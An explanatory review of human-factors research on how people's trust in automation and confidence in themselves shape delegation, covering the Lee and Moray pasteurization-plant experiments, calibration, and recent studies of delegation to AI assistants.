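# How Self-Confidence Affects Delegation to Automated Systems, and Why Small Differences in Initial Trust Matter

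## Trust, self-confidence and the decision to delegate

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have studied for decades how people choose between doing a task themselves and handing it to a machine. They first studied operators in industrial plants who could switch between manual and automatic control, and more recently people using AI assistants. Much of their work assumes that people weigh what they expect of the machine against what they expect of themselves.

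A bookkeeper has three hundred invoices to sort into expense categories, either by hand or with software. She may expect the software to get nearly all of them right. This expectation is her trust, an attitude she can hold without ever opening the program. She delegates if she chooses to let the software sort the invoices. Before posting the results to the ledger, she also chooses whether to check them, which means spending time and effort looking for errors. The software's capability is how many invoices it sorts correctly, which does not depend on her opinion.

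These four things often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. But the bookkeeper can trust the software and still do the work by hand, because there is little to do and the program takes half an hour to set up. She can also delegate to software she hardly trusts and then check every line, or trust the software completely and be wrong to do so.

Reliance is different from delegation. The bookkeeper relies on the software when she acts on its output, whether or not she checked it first. If she lets it sort the invoices, looks at the result and discards it, she has delegated without relying. Both can be partial, since she might give the software the invoices from regular suppliers and handle the unusual ones herself. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, an influential review of the field, describe reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, and they acknowledge that this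 simplifies a more graded process.

### What trust means

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter, because the bookkeeper would have no need to trust the software if she knew in advance which invoices it would get wrong, or if a misfiled invoice did no harm.

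A widely used definition from organisational research instead describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some writers use the word for the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these meanings using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour.

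To compare trust with self-confidence, we have to define trust separately from willingness to delegate. Suppose trust meant willingness to hand invoices over to software. A bookkeeper who kept them because she is fast and accurate would then count as distrusting the software, even if she thought highly of it. The measure of her trust would partly reflect her confidence in herself, so nobody could compare the two.

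Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, count Lee and See's definition of trust among the most cited, but point out that many trust scales mix questions about whether someone trusts a system with questions about whether the system is reliable. They doubt that researchers can separate the two cleanly, or always should. A study's trust score may therefore partly reflect how reliable participants thought the system was.

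Some philosophers argue that real trust needs a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. A program is capable of neither, so in their view people only rely on software, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. The objection also matters little if trust is defined only by what a person expects of the machine.

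Lee and See name three bases for this expectation, which they trace to 1992 work by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that.

The bookkeeper might trust the software because it sorted last month's invoices correctly, because she understands that it matches supplier names against a list, or because the vendor sells it for this job. On her first morning with it, she has no record to go on and may have only the vendor's description. Her initial trust, which she holds before seeing the system perform, then rests largely on the software's purpose. Lee and See add that trust can be volatile when it has only one basis and tends to be sturdier when it has several.

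### Self-confidence and the gap

Self-confidence is a person's current estimate of how well they can do a particular task themselves. It varies by task and can change over time. The bookkeeper may feel confident with domestic suppliers but unsure about foreign tax codes, and an afternoon of corrections from the accountant may lower her confidence with both.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish self-confidence, which changes from moment to moment, from self-efficacy, which they treat as an enduring personality trait. Many psychologists apply "self-efficacy" to beliefs about a single task, but the distinction is still useful. A person who generally believes she can cope with whatever work brings may doubt today that she can sort these invoices, and that doubt is what affects whether she opens the software.

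Self-confidence also differs from skill. Gao and Lee's model of the decision separates four quantities: the true capability of the automation, the true capability of the person working by hand, and the person's belief about each. Trust is based on the person's belief about the automation, and self-confidence on their belief about themselves. The true capabilities affect the decision only through these beliefs.

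The central idea is that people tend to delegate a task when they trust the machine more than themselves, and to keep it when they trust themselves more. The gap is trust minus self-confidence, so it is positive when a person expects more of the machine than of herself.

Trust alone cannot predict whether people will use a system, because two people can trust it equally but differ in how well they expect to do the task themselves. Suppose two bookkeepers both expect the software to sort 94 invoices in 100 correctly. One has handled this client for years and expects to get 98 right herself, while the other started last week and expects to get 85 right. The gap between trust and self-confidence is minus 4 for the veteran and plus 9 for the newcomer, so the veteran will probably sort by hand and the newcomer will probably use the software.

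The difference in skill affects the decision to delegate through the two estimates. If the newcomer wrongly believed she could also get 98 right, she would be as likely as the veteran to do the invoices herself.

The gap between trust and self-confidence is a simplification. It can be zero for someone who thinks both she and the software are excellent, or for someone who thinks both are hopeless, and the second person has far more reason to check the output. Lee and See list other influences on the decision, including workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation. People also sometimes let a machine run to learn how it behaves, even if the result is worse. Circumstances can stop someone from acting on her decision, as when an operator means to use the automation but has no time to switch it on.

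The subtraction may also compare two different kinds of judgement. Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI includes moral judgements, such as whether a system seems honest, as well as judgements of performance. Self-confidence in a task has no obvious counterpart to the moral part. The bookkeeper might think the software is more accurate than she is and still keep her clients' invoices away from it because she doesn't trust the vendor with the data. If we measured the gap only in accuracy, we would wrongly expect her to delegate.

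People's stated trust in a system does not always match how they use it. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also describe emerging evidence that some people call a system untrustworthy but still let its advice change their judgement. The rule about the gap therefore describes a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is and for which machines it holds.

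### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Delegation can go wrong in two ways, and their standard names, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). People misuse automation when they rely on it but should not, and they disuse it when they neglect or underuse a system that would have helped.

Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

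Parasuraman and Riley include failures of monitoring among the results of overreliance, so a person can be right to delegate and still misuse the system by never checking what it does. A ship's officers have good reason to let a machine steer through a long night, but someone should still compare the position it reports with another source.

The second concerns disuse, which depends on the person as well as the machine. If accuracy is all that counts, the veteran who sorts 98 invoices in 100 correctly loses nothing by ignoring software that sorts 94, and her refusal is not disuse. The same refusal from someone who sorts 85 is. (If the invoices have to be in the ledger by five o'clock, the veteran's case looks different too.)

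Calibration is how closely a belief about capability matches the actual capability. Lee and See credit this use of the term to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994), and they illustrate it by plotting a person's trust against the automation's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse.

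They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so someone who trusts an excellent system barely more than a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The bookkeeper's software may be excellent with printed invoices from regular suppliers and poor with handwritten ones. If she trusts it moderately with both, her trust could be right on average but too low for the printed invoices and too high for the handwritten ones.

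Self-confidence can also be badly calibrated, and because the decision to delegate depends on a comparison, misjudging oneself does as much harm as misjudging the machine. Suppose the software actually sorts 94 in 100 correctly and the veteran 98. If she judges the software correctly but thinks she would manage only 90 herself, she delegates, which leads to four more mistakes per hundred. If she instead rates the software at 84 and herself at 88, both beliefs are ten too low, but she keeps the task, which is the better choice on accuracy. She needs to be right only about which of them is more accurate, which is guaranteed if both beliefs are correct but not if only one is.

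### Where the idea came from

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might govern relations between people and automation much as it governs relations between people. Bonnie Muir developed the suggestion into a theory in the late 1980s, drawing on research on human relationships.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, presents Muir's 1994 version of the model as a grid. The rows come from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who described trust as expecting certain things of others, including competence in their role and responsibility towards those who depend on them. The columns come from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, psychologists who studied close relationships and described trust as moving from predictability to dependability to faith. Each cell describes what a person expects of the other party at that level of experience. For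 example, a new user might expect only that the software will do today what it did yesterday, while a long-time user might have faith that it will handle kinds of invoices it has never processed.

In 1987 Muir proposed ways to calibrate users' trust so that it fits the machine, which sometimes means lowering it. She recommended that designers make the machine's behaviour easier to observe and interpret, tell users plainly how reliable it is, and give them more authority over which tasks it does. She also recommended training to correct the particular mistaken beliefs that lead users to trust a machine too much or too little.

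Her claim that the stages occur in a fixed order has held up less well. Lee and See argue that predictability, dependability and faith correspond to information about a system's performance, process and purpose, and that people use whichever kind they have. Someone who meets a new system with a clear description and no track record may well begin with faith.

Muir's account dealt mainly with trust in the machine. John Lee's dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), added operators' confidence in their own manual control. Lee asked operators of a simulated plant to rate both this confidence and their trust in the automatic controllers, and used the two ratings together to explain when they used the automation. Lee and Moray's later work on the gap between trust and self-confidence grew out of this dissertation.

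The gap between trust and self-confidence raises two questions. The first is how it affects people's decisions about whether to delegate and whether to check the machine's output. The second is why its starting value might matter, when experience ought to correct a poor first guess. Lee and See suggest that it might matter because a small difference in initial trust may lead one person to switch the automation on and another to work by hand, after which they learn from different evidence.

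## The pasteurization plant experiments and the trust-minus-confidence rule

John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice in a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could run the process by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. The simulation was a microworld, a version of a real system that keeps the essential parts but is simple enough for a controlled experiment. Lee ran four experiments with the plant for his dissertation. He and Moray also published two articles, one in 1992 on how trust responded to faults and one in 1994 on how trust and self-confidence together related to the use of automation.

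### What the operators did

Lee's plant had three automatic controllers. Katrina See used a later version of the plant in a 2002 experiment, and Gao and Lee describe her procedure. Participants made orange juice by setting the rates of two pumps, one for raw juice and one for steam, and adjusting a heater. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. The simulation included the time lags and feedback loops of a real plant, so manual control took some practice.

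See's 24 participants each completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began under automatic control, which operators could switch off at any time. The first day consisted of training and six fault-free trials. Each of the next two days began with six more fault-free trials, followed by ten in which either automatic or manual control had faults that grew steadily larger. Half the operators experienced the automatic faults first, and the other half experienced the manual faults first. Making manual control faulty allowed See to reduce the operators' own capability as well as the machine's.

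Lee and Moray asked operators to rate their trust after every trial, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives one of their questions: "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" Operators also rated their self-confidence, so the researchers could compare both ratings, trial by trial, with how much each operator used the automation.

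### How trust changed after a fault

In Lee's first experiment, both temporary and permanent faults affected trust over several trials. Trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered. With a permanent fault, it declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe these changes. In an equation of this kind, trust moves towards a new level at a speed that depends on how far it still has to go, so it moves fastest at first and then slows down. For separate trials, we can write it like this:

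trust now = previous trust + k × (the trust that current performance deserves − previous trust)

The constant k lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller k means more inertia. Gao and Lee use 0.5, which they say fitted the data in Lee and Moray's 1992 article. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a controller at 8, and then the controller develops a fault that lowers the trust it deserves to 4. With k at 0.5, her rating falls to 6 after the first faulty trial, 5 after the second and 4.5 after the third. If an engineer then repairs the controller completely, the operator's rating rises to 6.25 after one trial and about 7.1 after two, which is still below the 8 that the controller now deserves.

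The equation predicts that her trust will eventually return to 8, but Lee and Moray found in 1992 that trust did not fully recover when the automation's reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who have switched to manual control find it hard to observe the automation and notice the improvement.

Trust also depended on the kind of fault. In experiments with a similar plant, published in 1996, Bonnie Muir and Moray found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This makes sense if operators care whether they can compensate. An operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10 percent too fast, but she can do little about one that is sometimes slightly fast and sometimes slightly slow.

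The effect of a fault's size may depend on the setting. Muir found that trust fell as faults grew larger. The EUROCONTROL review contrasts this with Moffa and Stokes's (1997) work on a medical decision-support system, which staff doubted only when discrepancies were large. One suggested reason is that the staff deferred to the system because they regarded it as expert. If so, small errors could go uncorrected for a long time.

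Operators usually distrusted only the controller that had failed. Both pairs of researchers found that a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But distrust did spread within a single component. When a pump's display performed badly, Muir and Moray's operators also lost trust in the pump's control system, which was working well. A single trust rating for "the system" can hide these differences, so it matters which part of the plant operators are asked about.

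### Trust and self-confidence as separate judgements

Subtracting self-confidence from trust is only useful if people judge the two separately. If operators who trusted the controllers less were always more self-confident by the same amount, one rating would be enough.

Lee and Moray checked this in 1994 with a multitrait-multimethod analysis, which tests whether different measures of the same attitude agree better than measures of different attitudes do. Lee and See report that trust was specific to each controller and independent of self-confidence.

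The two ratings also respond to different events. According to the EUROCONTROL review, models of operators' behaviour suggest that trust falls after something the system does, such as giving a false diagnosis, while self-confidence falls after something that happens to the operator, such as an accident. See's data show a similar pattern. In one of her conditions, self-confidence dropped slightly when manual control was faulty and rose considerably when operators took manual control during automation faults.

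But trust and self-confidence are not completely separate. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), who also used a simulated pasteurization plant, found that faults in the automation lowered operators' self-confidence as well as their trust, and that both recovered once the faults stopped. The EUROCONTROL review's general explanation is that a system's reliability affects self-confidence when operators can't easily tell their own effect on the plant from the automation's. If the juice burns and an operator doesn't know whether she or the controller caused it, she may think less of both. The gap between her trust and her self-confidence would then change less than either rating.

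### Predicting when operators used the automation

Lee's second experiment tested whether trust and self-confidence together could account for operators' choices. He used an autoregressive moving average vector (ARMAV) model, a time-series model that handles several series together ("vector"). It predicts a quantity from its own earlier values ("autoregressive") and from other quantities measured at the same intervals, and the effects of recent unexplained disturbances can carry over ("moving average").

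Gao and Lee describe three things on which use of the automation depended in this model: the gap between trust and self-confidence, how much the operator had used the automation before, and the operator's individual bias. In a simplified form, the prediction is:

use on this trial = a × use on the last trial + b × gap + the operator's bias

In this example with invented numbers, a is 0.5, each point of the gap adds 10 percentage points, and the operator's bias is 20 percentage points. She ran the plant automatically for 40 percent of the last trial, and she now trusts the automation 2 points more than herself. Her predicted use is 20 (from the last trial) + 20 (from the gap) + 20 (from her bias), or 60 percent. Then a fault changes the gap to minus 2. Her predicted use falls to 30 percent on the next trial and 15 percent on the one after. Her use takes several trials to adjust to the new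 gap because each prediction depends partly on her previous use.

According to the EUROCONTROL review, operators in Lee and Moray's model start with some level of trust, and after that only their one or two most recent experiences have any effect. But an old fault can still matter indirectly, because trust on each trial partly reflects earlier trials. If k is 0.5 in the trust equation, half of a fault's initial effect remains after one trial, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

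Lee and See write that the time-series equation accounted for between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance, which is how much use differed across trials and operators. A model that predicted every value exactly would account for all of it. The range matches Lee's dissertation, which gives 60.9 to 86.5 percent for the use of the three automatic controllers, so the model predicted use of some controllers much better than others. These percentages are for the model with individual biases included, a detail that Lee and See leave out when they give the figure.

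Suppose one operator ran the plant automatically on nearly every trial and another hardly ever did, while both reported the same gap between trust and self-confidence. A model with a separate bias constant for each could account for most of the difference without using the gap at all. Past use also predicts behavior without the gap, because someone who used the automation on the last trial will probably use it on this one. The 60.9 to 86.5 percent therefore measures how well the gap, past use and bias predict together, and the gap's own share must be smaller.

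Lee's third experiment still gives some reason to take the model seriously. It repeated the second with different faults, and the model again described how operators used the automation. The individual bias constants also corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they seem to reflect something real about the operators, although a person's general attitude is not the same as her trust in a particular controller.

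In his fourth experiment, Lee looked at where operators got their information and found that they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. An operator can evidently leave a distrusted controller running and watch it closely, which the percentage of time under automatic control does not measure. Lee also calculated how likely operators were to look at one piece of information immediately after another, and found that certain sequences were associated with poor performance.

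### Why use follows an S-shaped curve

Operators' use of the automation changed more abruptly than in the equation above, where it rises steadily with the gap between trust and self-confidence. Gao and Lee report that operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. Operators tended to use full automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and full manual control when it did not. In See's data, too, operators typically spent either all or none of a trial under automatic control.

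An S-shaped curve fits this behaviour better than a straight line does. Gao and Lee write it as a logit function:

probability of automatic control = 100 / (1 + e^(−s(gap − b)))

The number s sets how steep the curve is, and b sets the gap at which automatic and manual control are equally likely. For illustration, let s be 1 and b be 0, and measure the gap in points on the ten-point scale:

| Trust minus self-confidence | Chance of automatic control |
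|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

When the gap between trust and self-confidence rises from 0 to 1, the chance of automatic control goes up by 23 percentage points, but a rise from 2 to 4 adds only 10. If an operator already trusts the controllers far more than herself, more trust will barely change how likely she is to use them, and a fault that lowers her trust by one point may have no visible effect. The same drop could change the decision of someone who trusts the controllers about as much as herself.

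The 50 percent in the middle of the table is a probability across many trials. An operator whose trust equals her self-confidence is more likely to use automatic control throughout some trials and manual control throughout others than to split each four-minute trial evenly between the two.

The curve can also be centred away from zero. Gao and Lee say that operators in both Lee and Moray's data and See's leaned towards automatic control. An operator with this leaning may use the automatic controllers even when she trusts herself slightly more than them. In See's experiment, part of the leaning could have come from the procedure, since each trial started under automatic control and stayed that way unless the operator changed it.

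Operators may have committed so fully to one mode because switching takes effort. They would wait until the gap between trust and self-confidence was large enough to make a switch worthwhile, then stay with their choice. Gao and Lee could reproduce this pattern in a simulation only by adding such a threshold.

### Tests with drivers, pilots and supposed human partners

Juice plants are an unusual setting, and other researchers looked for the same comparison between trust and self-confidence elsewhere. Lee and See cite studies of machining and of a remotely operated robot in which these were the critical factors. They also describe several studies that compared different groups of people or situations.

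Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) studied drivers using a navigation aid that sometimes made errors. Some were in a familiar city, where their self-confidence was high, and others in an unfamiliar one, where it was low. The errors reduced trust and reliance more among the drivers who knew the city.

The effect on reliance is what we would expect if people compare the machine with themselves. Drivers who know the streets can ignore a poor navigation aid more easily than visitors, who have little else to go on. The larger drop in trust in the familiar city is more surprising, since the aid was no worse there. Perhaps drivers who knew the streets noticed more of the errors or recognised how bad they were. If so, knowing a task well raises self-confidence and also gives a person better evidence about the machine.

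Victor Riley compared students with pilots in a laboratory task that had no direct connection to any real system. The students tended to be more self-confident than the pilots, to distrust the automation and to hand over fewer tasks. Lee and See say that these results were attributed to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. The students' behaviour fits the rule, but because they differed from the pilots in both self-confidence and trust, it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

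The gap between trust and self-confidence may not reflect the difficulty people face when both are low. In a study by Lee, Gore and Campbell (1999), drivers with low trust in automated hazard signs and low self-confidence were in a double bind, and their workload increased.

The EUROCONTROL review reports that Riley's participants took longer to return to an automated system after a failure when the risk was high than when it was low. Two people with the same ratings might therefore act differently if a mistake would have far worse consequences for one of them.

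Lewandowsky and colleagues asked whether delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a person. Participants in their plant could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller, and others to another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about their partner.

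According to Lee and See, trust developed in much the same way whether participants thought their partner was a human or a machine, and it dropped quickly when the partner's performance declined. But trust was more closely related to delegation when participants thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a human, they also seemed to consider how others saw them, and were more likely to delegate if they thought they were seen as untrustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people may feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a human partner. The gap between trust and self-confidence may therefore predict delegation to machines better than delegation to colleagues.

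A more recent dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, separates automation that is always present from automation that people can turn on and off. It describes a small body of research suggesting that decisions to use the second type depend on trust combined with self-confidence, and are not affected by the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty. This would fit the view that capability affects these decisions only through what people believe about it.

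### How far the results can be trusted

Several of these studies were small. See's 24 participants were spread over four conditions, and the average trust and self-confidence that Gao and Lee plot for one condition come from six people's ratings. With so few people, one unusual operator can distort the result. Gao and Lee's model matched self-confidence poorly in one condition, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.82 or more in the others. They attribute much of the mismatch to a single participant whose self-confidence fell drastically when a fault began.

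*Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a later master's thesis from Purdue University, fitted a model of trust and self-confidence to data from 340 participants, a much larger sample than in the pasteurization experiments. The model treats both as hidden states and estimates them from people's behavior and self-ratings. The thesis finds that decisions to rely on an autonomous system vary in subtle ways with the combination of the two states. This supports Lee and Moray's decision to measure both, though subtracting one from the other may be too simple a way to combine them.

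The operators in the plant experiments also had more preparation than most people get with a new machine. See's operators had a day of training and practice before they met a fault, and by the end they had run the plant for about two and a half hours. Someone who opens an unfamiliar program at work may have no such experience of her own performance or the program's, so her ratings could be less stable and less predictive.

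Results can differ between groups of operators, even with the same task and a training programme. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated Muir and Moray's 1996 procedure with undergraduates. Muir and Moray had found that faith mattered most early on, but in the repeat, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. The undergraduates also used automatic control more than manual control. The study tested how trust develops, so it does not show whether Lee and Moray's findings about the gap between trust and self-confidence would hold up.

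A failure in real work can have much worse consequences than burnt juice in an experiment. The EUROCONTROL review describes interviews with four air traffic controllers who were very concerned about whether they could trust proposed automated tools. A typical comment was that a tool that failed "would never be trustworthy again". Operators in the pasteurization plant, by contrast, regained much of their trust within a few trials. The review also notes that controllers came to accept and rely on an automatic collision-warning system despite its known reliability problems, so controllers may react less harshly to a failure than they say they would.

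The hardest problem is establishing whether trust affects use. Lee and Moray introduced the faults themselves, so they had good grounds for saying that faults lowered trust. But they did not set operators' trust directly, so the link between trust and use is only a correlation. An operator might switch to manual control because she sees the juice burning, and then give the controller a low rating for the same reason. Her trust would predict her behaviour without having caused it. The choice could also affect the ratings, since people who have just chosen manual control may rate their own skill more highly to justify it. And asking operators to rate both trust and self-confidence after every trial may have encouraged them to make a comparison they would not otherwise have made.

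Separating these explanations requires changing what operators believe about a controller while keeping its performance the same. Lewandowsky and colleagues partly did this by presenting the same controller as either a machine or a person, but this could also have affected who participants felt was responsible. A closer test would give two groups the same controller and tell only one group that it had an excellent record.

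## Whether trust or self-confidence weighs more with current AI assistants

Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the two equal weight. If that is right, a ten-point rise in a person's trust in an AI assistant should increase her likelihood of delegating as much as a ten-point drop in her self-confidence. To test this, researchers have to record the two ratings separately and estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

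Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied 240 American adults. Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200 trials. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips, and answered questions about pictures that required everyday knowledge. The same AI assistant was available for every task, and the researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. They varied the order of the tasks, so some people first used the assistant on its most accurate task and others on its least accurate.

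On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and, if they had given one, their own. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial and how confident they were of doing the task correctly themselves. The AI rating is a narrow measure of trust, since it covers only accuracy, but it is close to what the simple rule requires.

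Each rating came before the choice it was used to predict, so that choice can't have influenced the rating, although earlier choices could have. In the pasteurization plant, the choice being predicted could have influenced the rating.

### How close the two effects were

Both ratings predicted delegation. In a logistic model that included both, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence. These coefficients are directly comparable only because Biswas and colleagues rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of delegating when a rating goes from the bottom of its scale to the top.

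Suppose a participant is equally likely to delegate or not. If her belief in the AI rises by 20 points, her chance of delegating rises from 50 to about 59 percent. If her self-confidence rises by 20 points instead, her chance falls to about 42 percent. If both rise by 20 points, it is 52 percent, almost unchanged, which is roughly what the simple rule predicts.

Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the dominant driver of delegation, but their figures only weakly support that. The two coefficients differ in size by 0.38, and they report no test of whether this difference could be due to chance. The coefficients have standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.47, which is larger than the difference itself, so the data are consistent with equal weights.

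A rating that varies more can also matter more in practice, even if a one-point change in either rating has the same effect. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy between 30 and 90 percent, so participants had good reason to change their minds about it. Nothing in the design changed participants' own ability as much. Participants also saw how the AI did on every trial, whether or not they had used it, but saw how they did themselves only when they had answered. They therefore had more evidence about the AI than about themselves, and people may give more weight to beliefs they have better evidence for.

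One sentence in the paper's introduction contradicts its results. It says that self-confidence did not predict delegation once belief in the AI was taken into account, but in the results the effect of self-confidence strengthened from −1.12 on its own to −1.54 (p < .001) when belief was added. The abstract agrees with the results, so the sentence in the introduction looks like a mistake.

The estimated effect of self-confidence can grow when trust is added as a second predictor. This happens if people who rate themselves highly also tend to rate the AI highly, perhaps because the task looks easy or because they use the top of every scale. Trust has the opposite effect on delegation, so it hides part of the effect of self-confidence when the two rise together.

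Before the first trial of each task, self-confidence had no significant effect on delegation. The estimate was −0.23 with a standard error of 0.62, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1.4 to +1.0, a range that includes an effect as large as the one across all trials. The estimate comes from 720 choices and a model that left out belief in the AI, so self-confidence could have affected delegation from the start without the analysis detecting it.

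Both effects were modest. Suppose one participant rates the AI at 90 and herself at 40, and another rates the AI at 40 and herself at 90. If we centre the model on an even chance of delegating, the first delegates about 70 percent of the time and the second about 30. Operators in the pasteurization plant came much closer to always or never delegating. Some of the contrast could come from pooling 240 people with different tendencies to delegate, which flattens the curve, but many individual choices clearly went against the ratings.

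The link between belief and delegation also varied by task. It was strongest for grammar and weakest for pictures. Biswas and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since people were already delegating most of the picture questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a logistic model already allows for smaller changes in probability when the probability is high. Perhaps some participants delegated the picture questions regardless of what they thought of the AI. It is hard to say more because the AI's accuracy changed with the task, and no participant saw it do well at grammar or badly at pictures.

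### How participants revised their beliefs

If delegation follows belief, it matters how quickly belief follows the evidence. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule, which gives the right size of change in a belief after each new observation. They treated a participant's starting belief as if it came from a number of answers she had already seen. For each new answer, the ideal change is

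change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, n is the number of imagined earlier answers, and t is the number of real answers so far, including the new one. If a participant starts at 60 percent and n is 9, a correct first answer should take her to 64 percent and a wrong one to 54. This is the trust equation from the pasteurization experiments, except that k shrinks as evidence builds up instead of staying constant.

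To estimate n, the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right and if it turned out wrong. Someone who expects to change her mind a lot has a small n. In the strictest version of the analysis, actual changes were 52 percent as large as the ideal ones, so the participant in the example would have moved to about 62 or 57. Other versions gave 47 to 49 percent.

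People seem to have been slow to learn, but the benchmark depends on their own forecasts. On the first trial, the "ideal" change is the one the participant said she would make, so if people overestimate how much they would change their minds, they will look slow to learn. The strictest analysis also used fewer than half of the trials, because many forecasts failed the researchers' quality checks. For instance, some people expected to think better of the AI after a mistake. Filling the gaps with a fixed n of 5, 10 or 20 made little difference.

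Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When a participant's estimate of the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same and good work in one area is at least some evidence of a system's general quality.

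The three points may also arise because some people rate any AI highly on any task, in which case nothing has carried over. Participants who said they were more inclined to trust automation in general started each task with higher estimates, by about eight points for each step on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank from 0.30 to 0.04 and was no longer significant. That comparison is weak, though, because each person contributed only two observations, and the method tends to underestimate carry-over when there are so few.

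The order of the tasks gives better evidence, because the researchers controlled it. Participants expected about five points more of the AI on the next task when its accuracy on the previous one was 90 percent rather than 30 percent. A general fondness for AI can't explain that difference. So beliefs about the assistant carried over between tasks, but probably by less than the three-in-ten figure suggests.

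### Evidence that self-confidence weighs more

Chong, Zhang and colleagues studied the same two beliefs in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022) and reached a different conclusion. According to the summary of their work in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), self-confidence may contribute more to reliance than confidence in the AI does.

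The two studies examined different decisions. Chong and colleagues studied whether people accept or reject an AI's suggestions, while Biswas and colleagues studied whether people have the AI answer at all. A person who has seen a suggestion can compare it with her own answer. If the two disagree, she has to judge how sure she is of that particular answer, and her view of the AI's general record may matter less. Someone deciding whether to hand over a question she has not yet tried has no answer to compare, so she has to rely on the AI's record and her own.

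Feedback could matter too, because participants who see the correct answer after every trial, as in the study by Biswas and colleagues, can learn within a few trials how good the AI is. Without that feedback, people know little about the AI, and their self-confidence may be the best guide they have. Ratings of trust and self-confidence are also harder to separate when an AI displays its own confidence, because the user's self-confidence may partly reflect the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and that immediate feedback on their decisions weakened this effect.

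How researchers word the question also affects the result. Answers about confidence in the AI's next answer reflect its recent performance, and should track delegation more closely than answers about confidence in the AI in general. No study has tested whether any of these differences explains the disagreement, which would require varying the type of decision and the feedback in the same experiment.

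Other research on external aids suggests that both trust and self-confidence matter. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* describes studies of reminders and study notes in which people weighed both their confidence in the aid and their confidence in their own memory.

### What happens when the task gets harder

If people delegate according to their beliefs, making a task harder should change their behaviour only when it changes those beliefs. Colleen Patton tested this in experiments for her dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*.

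In Patton's first experiment, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up, while also matching the barcodes on incoming packages. An automated alert could tell them when a truck was ready, but it was wrong on 2 trials in 15. Patton made the barcodes either easy or hard to tell apart. After trying the job with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for the next block of trials.

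The harder barcodes lowered performance on both jobs, and students rated the work as more demanding. But between 55 and 60 percent turned the alert on whether the barcodes were hard or easy. Although they did worse with hard barcodes, their self-confidence with the trucks barely changed (6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 with easy ones). Their trust in the alert didn't change much either, so they had no new reason to turn it on.

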